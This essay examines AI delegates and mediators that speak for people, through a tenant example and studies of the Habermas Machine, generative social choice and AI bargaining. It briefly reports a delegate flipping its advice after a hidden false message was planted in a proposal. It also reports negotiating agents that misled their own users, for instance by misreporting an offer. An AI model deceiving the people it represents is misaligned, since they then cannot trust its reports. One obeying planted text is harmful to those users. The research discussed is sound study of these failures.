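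An AI stand-in that matches a person's past decisions, or even their reasons in one case, may not represent them reliably. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist built a system to copy the recommendations of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes in his instructions noticeably shifted the rate. He also built a delegate for himself, which matched both his vote and his reasons on a difficult proposal about Microsoft. It reversed its advice after he hid a message in the proposal falsely claiming that major investors supported it.

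Suppose the delegate votes against the music room and the proposal passes by thirty votes anyway. The error didn't change the result, but it can still count because the standard uses expected payoffs. If there was a 2% chance that one vote would decide the matter, and the room is worth 100 points to Nadia, the delegate's vote lowered her expected payoff by 2 points. In a larger group the chance would be smaller, so a stand-in could be completely wrong about someone and still score almost perfectly. A defender of the standard could include a procedure in which any tenant can block the proposal. The same delegate would then fail badly, so the verdict depends on which procedures the tester includes.

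Errors that are harmless one at a time can also add up. If the same delegate makes the same mistake about sixteen tenants who support the room, a thirty-vote win becomes a two-vote loss. Testing stand-ins together, as Jarrett and colleagues did, helps to reveal this. When they replaced a single critique, a model that compared the revised statements found little difference between good and bad stand-ins. The differences were larger when they replaced everyone's. They suspect that the mediator was ignoring critiques that stood out from the rest. A person with unusual views might therefore lose little by having a bad stand-in, because the mediator would have ignored them as well. Defenders can fairly blame the mediator for this, but a good score still shows only that someone did no worse than they would have in person, under a procedure that may have treated them badly.

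In the final case, another observant tenant, Leah, really is at 3 because she gets up early to pray. A delegate that knows only her age and religion gives the speech about prayer and early nights. It gets her position and reasons right, and the outcome is the same as if she had attended. Calling this misrepresentation would imply that Leah's view is less her own because others share it. A system that avoided typical views so as not to stereotype anyone would misrepresent her.

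Still, the delegate was right by luck, since it would have given the same speech if Leah had wanted the room. A defender of the outcome standard can separate accuracy from reliability and test reliability by running the delegate for many people with Leah's profile. Nadia's case would then expose the problem. A more direct test is to change Leah's stated view, keep her age and religion the same, and see whether the speech changes. This delegate can't pass that test because it has no record of her view.

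Comparing a stand-in to the person's presence is also difficult because people change their minds when they take part. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but it means that a stand-in that perfectly defends Nadia's 8 could produce a different outcome from Nadia, who might have listened to a neighbour with a newborn baby and settled for less. Participants were also more satisfied when they took part themselves, and how accurately they thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction.

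### Stated preferences or best interests

So far, a good stand-in has been one that gives the 8 Nadia would have given if asked. A stand-in could instead be judged by whether it does what is good for her. Political theorists have long argued over this choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as whether representatives should act as delegates or trustees. A delegate in this narrower sense follows the preferences of the people they represent, while a trustee follows their own judgement of what would be best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. An AI delegate such as Nadia's could be built for either role.

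Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using language models that are now old. They generated 100 fictional American voters, each with a biography that included political affiliation, religion and income. For the delegate role, they asked a model to predict how the person would vote on a policy. For the trustee role, they had it rate from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person. In one version the model gave separate ratings for the short and long term, which the researchers combined:

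value = α × short-term rating + (1 − α) × long-term rating

The trustee weights the short term by α, between 0 and 1, and the long term by 1 − α, then votes for the option with the higher value. Maria, a fictional voter, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, the model rated a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. Yes is worth 70 − 15α and no is worth 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes whenever the short term has less than half the weight. In the delegate role, the model's answer mentioned her parents but predicted a no vote, mainly because of her party and her business background.

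Maria's case and the overall results both suggest that the delegate role can be more open to stereotypes. The researchers recorded how each model voted on contested policies when it had no biography to consider. In the delegate role, votes cast on behalf of Democrats matched the model's own no-biography vote 92% of the time and those on behalf of Republicans 19%, a gap of 73 points. In the trustee role, where the model judged interests and gave most weight to the long term, the figures were 86% and 62%, a gap of 24 points.

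Some of the 73 points may be accurate, since real Democrats and Republicans do disagree. Fulay and colleagues can't say how much, because they had no real voters to check against. The trustee narrowed the gap mostly by moving Republicans towards the model's own opinions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that it understood people better. It replaced an assumption about their group with an assumption about what is good for everyone. This may help people on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, but it overrides their views on contested ones. The change was largest for Republicans and people on low incomes.

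In the delegate role, the model used so much group information because it had to predict views that nobody had stated. The Habermolt agents whose unprompted opinions were so similar also had to predict unstated views. Opinions varied more when an agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, although Low and colleagues had only 33 such cases to compare. Longer general profiles did not increase the variation.

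Once the person has stated a view, the trustee role becomes the riskier one. If Nadia's file contained her 8, a strict delegate would have to report it. A trustee could read the same 8, decide that a woman of 67 needs her sleep, and argue for a ban for her own good. It would keep its assumption about her age despite the one piece of information that should have corrected it. If the file were empty, the strict delegate would have nothing to report and should say so. Predicting her view from her age and religion would go beyond its role, even if the prediction were right.

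## Mediators that predict what each party would accept

Nadia's delegate spoke openly in her name. An AI mediator can also answer for her by dropping a proposal it expects her to refuse, and neither she nor her neighbours will know it did.

Human mediators make such guesses too. In caucus mediation, a mediator meets each side privately and then proposes terms that everyone might accept. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, uses language models to do a similar job. It predicts each person's reaction in a separate step, so we can see exactly where the mediator answers for the parties.

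### From opinions to a group statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system on groups, usually of five, who discussed British policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private. Opinions ran from 10 to 200 words and averaged 65.

One language model then drafted 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller one, the personalised reward model, scored every draft for every person, based on what that person had written. The researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

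P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If d is 0.1, the person has a 52% chance of preferring A, and if d is 3, the chance is 95%. The system used the scores only to rank the drafts for each person, so a 52% chance of preferring a draft counted as much as a 95% chance.

The predicted rankings then went into a simulated election under the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes the results form a circle and no statement does. Suppose that among nine people A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method scores a chain of wins by the number of votes for the winner in its weakest win. The chain from A through B to C scores 6, while C's direct win over A scores only 5, so A wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the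 vote, which matters when one model writes all of them.

The system repeated this procedure to produce several winning drafts, and participants saw and ranked only those. The Schulze method determined a winner from their real rankings, and each participant wrote a private critique of it. The system used the critiques to draft and select new statements, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round took about 15 minutes.

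### One wrong ranking

Three tenants are discussing the music room. Nadia wants it to stay open late but would accept closing at ten. Tom has the same preferences. Leah, who gets up early to pray, would rather have no music room. The mediator has three drafts: A keeps the room open until midnight, B closes it at ten, and C rejects the room. The mediator predicts Tom's and Leah's rankings correctly but mistakes Nadia for a mild opponent.

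| | Nadia's real ranking | Nadia's predicted ranking | Tom | Leah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A (midnight) | B (ten o'clock) | A (midnight) | C (no room) |
| Second choice | B (ten o'clock) | C (no room) | B (ten o'clock) | B (ten o'clock) |
| Third choice | C (no room) | A (midnight) | C (no room) | A (midnight) |

With Nadia's real ranking, A beats both B and C by two votes to one, but with the predicted ranking, B beats both A and C by the same margin, so the mediator proposes closing at ten. This looks like a sensible compromise, and Nadia may well approve it without learning that a majority preferred midnight. This error is harder for her to notice than her delegate's speech for a ban, which would have surprised her if she had read it.

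### What the 2024 study found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Tessler and colleagues collected their training and test data in 2023, with models that are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the procedure than about what current models can do.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and neither their statements nor the machine's went through a round of critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, although participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at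 capturing the majority's view. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly, even though the paper's abstract reports higher ratings for the machine on perceived fairness.

In three further sets of groups, participants chose the statement revised in response to critiques over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer whatever they have worked on longer, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which some of the new statements ignored the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that used the critiques. Groups also ended up less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side grew by about eight percentage points. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

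The researchers paid particular attention to minorities, meaning people on the less popular side of a question, not members of a religious or ethnic minority. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the two sides. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the initial statements was almost the same, at 0.29. In the revised statements its weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first drafts leaned towards the majority and drew objections from everyone else. Participants themselves, however, tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

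This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't just favor the majority. It is weaker evidence that the mediator understood each person, because a statement can fall at a fair point on the line even if the predictions behind it were wrong. In the music-room example, B lies between the majority's midnight and Leah's ban. The measure would record B as giving the minority extra weight, although the mediator had actually misread a member of the majority. The line also doesn't capture people's reasons, so it can't show whether the mediator passes over critiques that differ from the rest, as Jarrett and colleagues suspected when they worked with the same kind of mediator.

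The result also does not carry over to AI summaries in general, which usually involve no vote and no critiques. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, then compared how well AI summaries covered the views of those who said yes and those who said no. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) lists under-representation of minority voices among the persistent weaknesses that recent work has found in such summaries.

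### Where assumptions about groups could enter

The Habermas Machine is less exposed to stereotypes than a digital twin built from demographic facts. Its reward model uses a person's written opinion and critique, so the fact that Nadia is 67 or religious could affect its predictions only if her writing revealed it.

But a short opinion leaves some preferences unstated. "I would love to have a music room in our building" is long enough for the study's rules, but it doesn't mention closing times, so the model has to fill the gap with what people who write such things tend to want. If Nadia adds that she could play after evening prayers, the model might also draw on what it associates with religious people. Nobody has shown that the Habermas Machine does this, and the nearest evidence concerns other reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared their preferences with survey answers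 and found that they matched some demographic groups better than others, and that the order of the groups was similar across models.

The DeepMind team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a fair mediator must predict everyone's rankings equally well. They compare a model that misreads some people to an election with a confusing ballot, and say it is likely to disadvantage people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They also report that the sample used to train the machine had too few people over 65, Nadia's age group. The machine did equally well in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, but an overall result can hide a problem with one part of the sample, and the team calls for tests on particular groups.

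A wrong guess could go uncorrected if the person it concerns submits no critique. If Nadia writes nothing in the second stage, the model has only her first opinion, and her silence may mean that she is content, busy or uncomfortable writing. Minorities presumably gained extra weight in the revised statements through critiques from people who did object.

The procedure in the 2024 study started from each participant's own opinion, so it did not have to handle people who never responded. Although no such use has been reported, a landlord who wanted to include every tenant could fill the gap with a profile from the building's records. The reward model would then predict that tenant's rankings only from the groups they belong to, much as Nadia's delegate did.

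Some of these problems have partial remedies. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could track its uncertainty about each person, rather than settle on one ranking, and ask a clarifying question when that uncertainty is high. In Nadia's case, "Would you mind if it closed at ten?" would probably have been enough. They also propose showing people their predicted rankings and letting them make corrections, which few human mediators could offer.

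### Participants still have the last word

Defenders of the design can point out that the predictions only decide what people read. The participants rank the statements, criticise them and can refuse to endorse any of them. If Nadia thinks ten o'clock is too early, she can write that in her critique, and the model will have her own words on the point when it next predicts her ranking. Tessler and colleagues add that the system isn't meant to produce binding policies. But on Habermolt, which Low and colleagues describe, agents rank the statements in place of the participants, so a winner can emerge without anyone reading anything.

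This is a strong reply, and for this reason the Habermas Machine is much safer than a delegate that votes. But participants still can't choose an option they never saw. Nadia would object to a ban, but she has little reason to object to a compromise she can live with. So the harm is probably modest, with participants settling for a second choice. The harm also depends on how many options the operator shows. Tessler and colleagues mention that a version of the system could return only the predicted winner, which would leave participants nothing to compare it with.

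The drafts can restrict the choice before anything is predicted. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that the machine uses a fair vote to choose among statements that weren't generated by a fair procedure, which gives the language model a new kind of control over the agenda. Even perfect predictions won't help Nadia if none of the 16 drafts mentions midnight.

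Other critics think participants have too small a role even when the system works. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design confines people to private, individual tasks and reduces them to producing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection to making agreement the target, which is that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas did not hold that deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. The 2024 paper's answer is that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Privacy also has advantages that these objections leave out. Tenants can be frank when they never see who wrote what, and a misreading of Nadia stays inside the system, so her neighbours don't come to believe it.

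Participants would find it harder to keep control in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But by the last level the machine would be combining statements that already combine other statements, and Nadia's closing time might have been dropped at the first. The team names neighbourhood associations among the most practical early uses. They don't settle whether people would take part in good faith once something real was at stake, or would exaggerate their views to sway the result.

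### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses predictions for a different purpose. The goal is a short list of statements that reflects the range of opinion in a group without forcing everyone into one compromise. If five statements represent 100 people, each should represent 20 of them.

Their standard of fairness, balanced justified representation, requires that people can be assigned to the statements in equal numbers without ignoring any large, like-minded group. For n people and k statements, a group is ignored if it has at least n/k members and there is some statement and some rating θ such that every member would rate that statement at θ or higher and their assigned statement below θ.

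The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. A language model writes a statement that should please at least 20 people. The system predicts everyone's rating of it, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predictions, and sets them aside before moving on to the next statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list always meets their standard if the model can write the best possible statement for any set of people and perfectly predict any person's rating of any statement. If the system wrongly predicts that someone will rate the first statement highly, that person can be set aside and have no influence on the other four.

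For the current version of the paper, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and had GPT-4o predict their ratings of statements on a seven-point scale. The model read each person's long written answers, their ratings of four other statements, and their reasons for those ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average and put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time.

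As with digital twins, part of such a score can come from predicting what nearly everyone prefers. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models can predict individuals' preferences with 70% to 75% accuracy without any information about them. Fish and colleagues checked for this by comparing different people's ratings of the same statement. The model still ordered 83.3% of those pairs correctly, so it was distinguishing between people. It also had far more information than a 65-word opinion provides.

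In a new sample of 100 Americans, 84 said that the statement assigned to them from the finished list captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote in one go. But people in the new sample were matched to statements by their own ratings, and the original 100 never saw the list, so we can't tell from this result whether the system had understood the original group's views correctly.

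The guarantee also needs more than good average accuracy. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) acknowledge in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* that the original proof fails when predictions are imperfect. Their new guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. It depends partly on β, a limit on the error for every person and every statement. A single badly misjudged person is enough to make β large, so an average error of 0.93 is little indication of how strong the guarantee is. The theorem also can't establish how large GPT-4o's errors are, only what follows if they stay within the limit.

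For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a check that doesn't depend on the model. Participants would vote on the finished list and on statements written by other participants, and would adopt the list only if their votes revealed no ignored group. This would protect a bloc of 20 people whom the system had misread in the same way, but not Nadia if she were the only person misread.

### Commercial mediation and arbitration

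An AI system can help settle a dispute without modelling anyone's opinions. Nick Chan, who directs the AALCO Hong Kong Regional Arbitration Centre, describes an early example in The Standard. In 2019, the parties to a British dispute over £2,000 that had lasted three months turned to Smartsettle ONE, which uses algorithms to help each side adjust its bidding expectations, and settled in less than an hour. Chan points out that they disagreed only about a sum of money. A party can state a figure exactly, but a mediator that drafts paragraphs has to guess how people will react to wording they have never seen.

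Chan's own centre uses technology for paperwork, organising documents and scheduling, and leaves the critical moments of a negotiation to human mediators. None of those tasks requires predicting what a party would accept. He keeps people in charge because many disputes depend on an apology or on a compromise that preserves both sides' dignity. A mediator working from a party's age or religion would have to guess the most in such disputes. A party who is offered AI mediation should therefore find out whether the system drops proposals because of how it predicts she will react, and whether she can see and correct those predictions.

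## Worse terms, and why the represented person may not notice

Nadia might lose two hours of music in the evening because a mediator guessed wrong. The loss is easier to count when a stand-in bargains over money. Suppose the building work for the music room leaves her without a kitchen for a month, and she claims compensation from the landlord. If she handled the claim herself, she would ask for $1,000, he would offer $400, and they would meet halfway at $700.

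Her delegate, which knows little beyond her age and religion, could do worse in several ways. It might ask for only $600 because it assumes a retired, religious woman won't want a fight. It might ask for $1,000 but settle for $500 and a promise of quiet after nine, which is no use to her. Or it might base the claim on the disturbance to her prayers. The landlord could reply that her lease doesn't mention prayer, and her much stronger claim about the kitchen might never come up.

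### A low opening demand

If the two sides always meet halfway, then:

settlement = (demand + offer) / 2

Every dollar the delegate takes off the opening demand then costs Nadia 50 cents. If the delegate asks for $600 and the landlord still offers $400, she gets $500 instead of $700.

Real bargaining is less mechanical, but opening figures seem to matter a great deal when AI agents negotiate. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations and found a strong correlation between an agent's opening offer and its payout. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that their agents could work out what the other side valued but made little use of it, so final agreements depended heavily on the opening figures.

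The opening figure a language model suggests in a salary negotiation can depend on who is asking. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary a job applicant in Denver should request as an initial offer. The applicant was seeking a junior or senior post in one of five fields. In most versions the applicant also gave one personal detail, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee. The researchers ran each version 30 times on each model and compared the answers in pairs, for example those for men with those for women. The figures differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%), when chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. In many of these cases the models suggested less for women than for men. They also tended to suggest less for refugees and more for expatriates.

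The researchers then combined the details that had produced the highest and lowest averages. A "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The contrast is deliberately extreme, and few people would mention all three details in one question, but an assistant with memory may already have them from earlier conversations.

Ordinary fairness tests could miss this problem. When the same researchers told models to answer multiple-choice questions as members of different groups, only two of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests.

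The models in that study are now old, but newer ones give similar advice. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) put 80,000 queries to four later models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average of $5,820 is a poor guide to any particular model. In an earlier set of 6,000 open-ended queries, in which candidates stated their gender, recommendations for men averaged $2,408 higher.

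Neither study tested the effect of age or religion, and in both, the model only gave advice. A candidate who thinks the suggested figure is too low can ask for more. A delegate whose owner hasn't given it a figure would have to choose one, probably close to what it would have advised.

### A concession the person would not have made

Some AI agents concede easily whoever they represent. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as human players, but they tended to make concessions to get their proposals accepted. Assumptions about a person's group can also influence what an agent concedes.

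Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. The odds that a model gave remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as great for women's names as for men's, and the ratio was similar for parental leave. For men's names, the models gave higher priority to company shares, relocation assistance and salary increases. The prompts didn't mention children or what the candidate wanted. When 500 American adults rated the 25 items, they associated the women's priorities with caregivers and the men's with breadwinners. A delegate that followed such a ranking might give up salary to secure remote work for a woman who would rather have the money.

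Born and colleagues object to models applying an average preference to someone who hasn't stated her own, though they accept that women may value flexibility more on average. They also cite research in which the difference between men's and women's preferences shrank once people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in later pay. Average preferences are an especially weak defence for a delegate that could have asked its owner before trading away her salary.

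Assumptions about wealth can affect concessions too. Buyer agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) bargained less when they had a large budget. Once the budget reached the retail price, they tended to accept the first price below it. An agent that merely assumed its owner was rich might stop bargaining for the same reason.

An agent can also reveal what its owner is willing to pay without stating a figure. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of fictional customers whose spending limits ranged from $50 to $500. In one version, the agent received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often. Another model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the customer's limit. For each additional dollar in the true limit, the estimate rose by almost exactly a dollar, compared with only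 21 cents when the agent had been given a dollar budget and told to keep it secret. Deleting every mention of the customer's job and circumstances made little difference, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed enough to estimate the limit.

If the description is a stereotype, the seller learns what a typical member of the group would pay. This could raise the price for someone whose group seems richer than she is, or lower it for someone whose group seems poorer. The experiment ended with the estimates, so it doesn't show how much sellers would gain from them. Liu programmed the other side to exploit what it learned. One simple agent normally secured 70% of the gain available to its owner. When Liu added a sentence revealing the worst terms the owner would accept, the agent secured none of it. Liu notes that current AI counterparties often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

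### An argument the other side can dismiss

The delegate gave the landlord a complaint about prayer that was easier to reject than Nadia's own argument, so his answer to it doesn't show that her claim is weak. No experiment appears to have tested whether stereotyped arguments lead to worse settlements, but a recent study tested whether people offer less to a party because they believe it is an AI.

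In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a bargaining game for real money in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players proposed ways to divide 12 points by moving around a grid, and any two could agree on a split without the third. The points lost value over time, so everyone had a reason to agree quickly. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human, and none of them knew how they were labelled on the others' screens.

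In groups that contained both labels, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round (£0.725 against £0.879). Opponents' first proposals gave them about 0.7 points less, and final agreements included them slightly less often (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%). But most of the gap (71%) came from smaller payoffs in agreements that included them. They earned less even when all three players accepted the division, so agreement by a person or their delegate doesn't prove equal treatment.

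A person represented by an AI probably bears this cost. Some groups read that the AI players might be agents acting independently, while others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The researchers expected a smaller penalty in the second case because there was a person behind the machine. The penalty was nearly the same, at £0.148 per round compared with £0.160, although the data couldn't quite rule out a modest difference. This evidence comes from a simplified game with American participants, none of whom had delegated anything.

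The players could communicate only through their moves, so the penalty can't have come from anything they argued. Even a perfectly accurate delegate might face it. A stereotyped argument could add to the penalty by drawing attention to the person's group. Godazgar and colleagues took their game from earlier experiments in which women earned less than men, mostly because they were left out of agreements. If Nadia's delegate centred her case on her sex or religion, she might face prejudice against her group as well as against AI. Nobody seems to have tested both prejudices together.

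### Project Deal and the unnoticed disadvantage

Nadia could complain about a bad settlement if she recognised it as one. The best evidence that people may not recognise a bad deal comes from Project Deal, the market in which Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees and then traded their belongings for them. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. One copy would determine who actually exchanged what, but the participants didn't know which one or how the copies differed. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

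Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that the agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* also differed widely in skill.

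Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where either end meant the deal was unfair to one party. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each market, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

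With only 28 people, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the ranking can't show whether people had a mild preference for the stronger agent. Participants also ranked whole collections of goods, and someone might reasonably accept a worse price for a more interesting object. Still, they could compare the results of all four markets, while Nadia would see only one settlement in an ordinary dispute.

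In Anthropic's Project Deal, people represented by a weaker model lost money without noticing that they were at a disadvantage. A stereotyped delegate could cause a loss that is just as hard to notice. However, the experiment tested the strength of the models, not stereotyping. Anthropic assigned the weaker model at random and didn't report whether agents did worse for people of a particular age, sex or religion.

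The represented person may not notice the bias, because stereotyped choices often look sensible. A woman whose assistant suggests asking for remote work has no particular reason to suspect bias. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare the terms it gives men and women, but a candidate can't see the advice an otherwise identical man would have received.

Telling the delegate to be tough might not help Nadia much. Sellers in Project Deal who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for those prices, the instruction had no significant effect. Giving the delegate a figure of her own would probably help Nadia more, and it would also leave less room for assumptions about retired women.

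Staying in touch with the delegate helps too, provided the person contributes something. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, a simulated user answered the agent's questions and had to approve the final deal. Agents with such a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences. An initial conversation alone produced about half that gain. Users who replied only with remarks such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

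But in 14.3% of games, agents misled or improperly pressured their own users. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the real offer was $48. A represented person who relies on such a report could approve a poor settlement and believe she had checked it.

### Agents that bargain for different people

Few studies have compared how agents bargain for different kinds of people. *AgentFairBench* (2026) measures whether agents' actions vary by demographic group, but in hiring, lending and medical triage, where the agent makes decisions about people rather than bargaining for them.

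In a closer test, *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing $4,000. Although every participant had the same goal of capturing as much of that sum as possible, their individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results. Gender and personality both mattered even though the agents had no access to this information, and sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans.

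Differences like these most likely come from how people write their instructions. They show that delegating to an AI doesn't make everyone's results equal, but they aren't evidence that an agent bargains less hard because it has identified its owner as a woman.

No published study appears to have measured how much a stereotyped stand-in has worsened anyone's outcome in a real dispute. A direct test would have a delegate negotiate the same claim many times, changing only the owner's stated group. To find out what the owner lost, researchers would also need to know what the owner could have obtained without the delegate. In the dispute over Nadia's kitchen, the test might show that the delegate gets $200 less for a religious woman of 67 than for a secular man of 30. But if Nadia would have accepted the landlord's first offer of $400 to avoid an argument, she could still be better off with the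 delegate.

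## Disrespect in being treated as a typical member of a group

Suppose Nadia's delegate costs her nothing. The music room passes by thirty votes, the landlord pays her fairly for the month without a kitchen, and the speech about prayer and early nights changes nobody's mind. Then she reads the speech. She may well feel that it wronged her anyway, because it treated her as a typical religious woman of 67. Her complaint can be set out in steps:

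1. We owe it to people to treat them as individuals.
2. A stand-in that argues from someone's group, when it could have used evidence about that person, does not treat them as an individual.
3. If we fail to give people the treatment we owe them, we wrong them, even if they lose nothing else.
4. So speaking for someone through such a stand-in wrongs them, even if they lose nothing else.

Step 3 is the easiest to accept. A neighbour who secretly reads Nadia's diary and tells nobody has wronged her, although she is no worse off. Step 1 seems less obvious once one considers what it requires.

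### What treating someone as an individual means

On the simplest reading, treating people as individuals means never judging them by their group. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on computational profiling, gives the hypothetical example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and who urges an employer not to judge her by her group. The chapter also explains that such judgments are hard to avoid because all profiling, from a hunch to machine learning, uses features such as age or gender to predict what a particular person will do.

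In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) argues that the simple reading, which condemns all judgement by group, also condemns innocent judgements. She calls this the problem of absurdity. Her example is a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store and expects a stranger in a uniform to help her. The child judges the stranger by their apparent group and does nothing wrong. The simple reading would also condemn a good delegate that learns Nadia taught the piano and concludes, from what piano teachers generally want, that she would like a music room.

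Perhaps the wrong lies in treating someone *merely* as an example of a type, which Beeghly suggests could mean holding a view of them that resists change. The child would presumably be willing to learn more about the stranger, while some of the chatbots that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested kept their guess about a user's group after the user contradicted it. Such resistance probably makes stereotyping worse, but Beeghly argues that stereotyping can be wrong without it. In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff not to serve young troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked queer. The staff might have changed their minds if they had got to know these customers elsewhere, but they still wronged the people they turned away.

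The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a definition in 2011 that avoids the absurdity. You treat someone as an individual if and only if you take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or otherwise. The lost child meets this standard, but Nadia's delegate does not, because a single message to her would have shown what she thought.

Beeghly has two objections to this definition. First, people can wrong others even when they use all the information they have. She imagines a man on a bus who sees the protesters outside Dewey's and thinks of them as degenerates. He grew up in a sect that kept other views from him, and he can't get off to talk to anyone. Under the definition, he may have treated the protesters as individuals, which Beeghly finds impossible to believe. Second, the definition applies equally well to a cup. Under it, someone who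 misjudges a cup in her cupboard because she ignored some evidence has failed to treat the cup as an individual. The definition doesn't explain why such a failure matters only when it happens to a person.

A company could build an AI delegate that has no way to contact the person it represents. Nadia's view would then be unavailable to the delegate, which would pass the test because of a defect in its design. To avoid this, we have to ask what information was available to the people who built and deployed the delegate.

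### Giving weight to how people have shaped their lives

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argues that people differ from cups because they have autonomy, the capacity to shape their own lives. He argues that we can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, as long as we respect that autonomy. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, a later article on American constitutional law, he compares judging someone without regard to their choices to judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials.

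He derives two conditions from this. Under the character condition, anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. Under the agency condition, predictions about her choices must leave room for her to choose.

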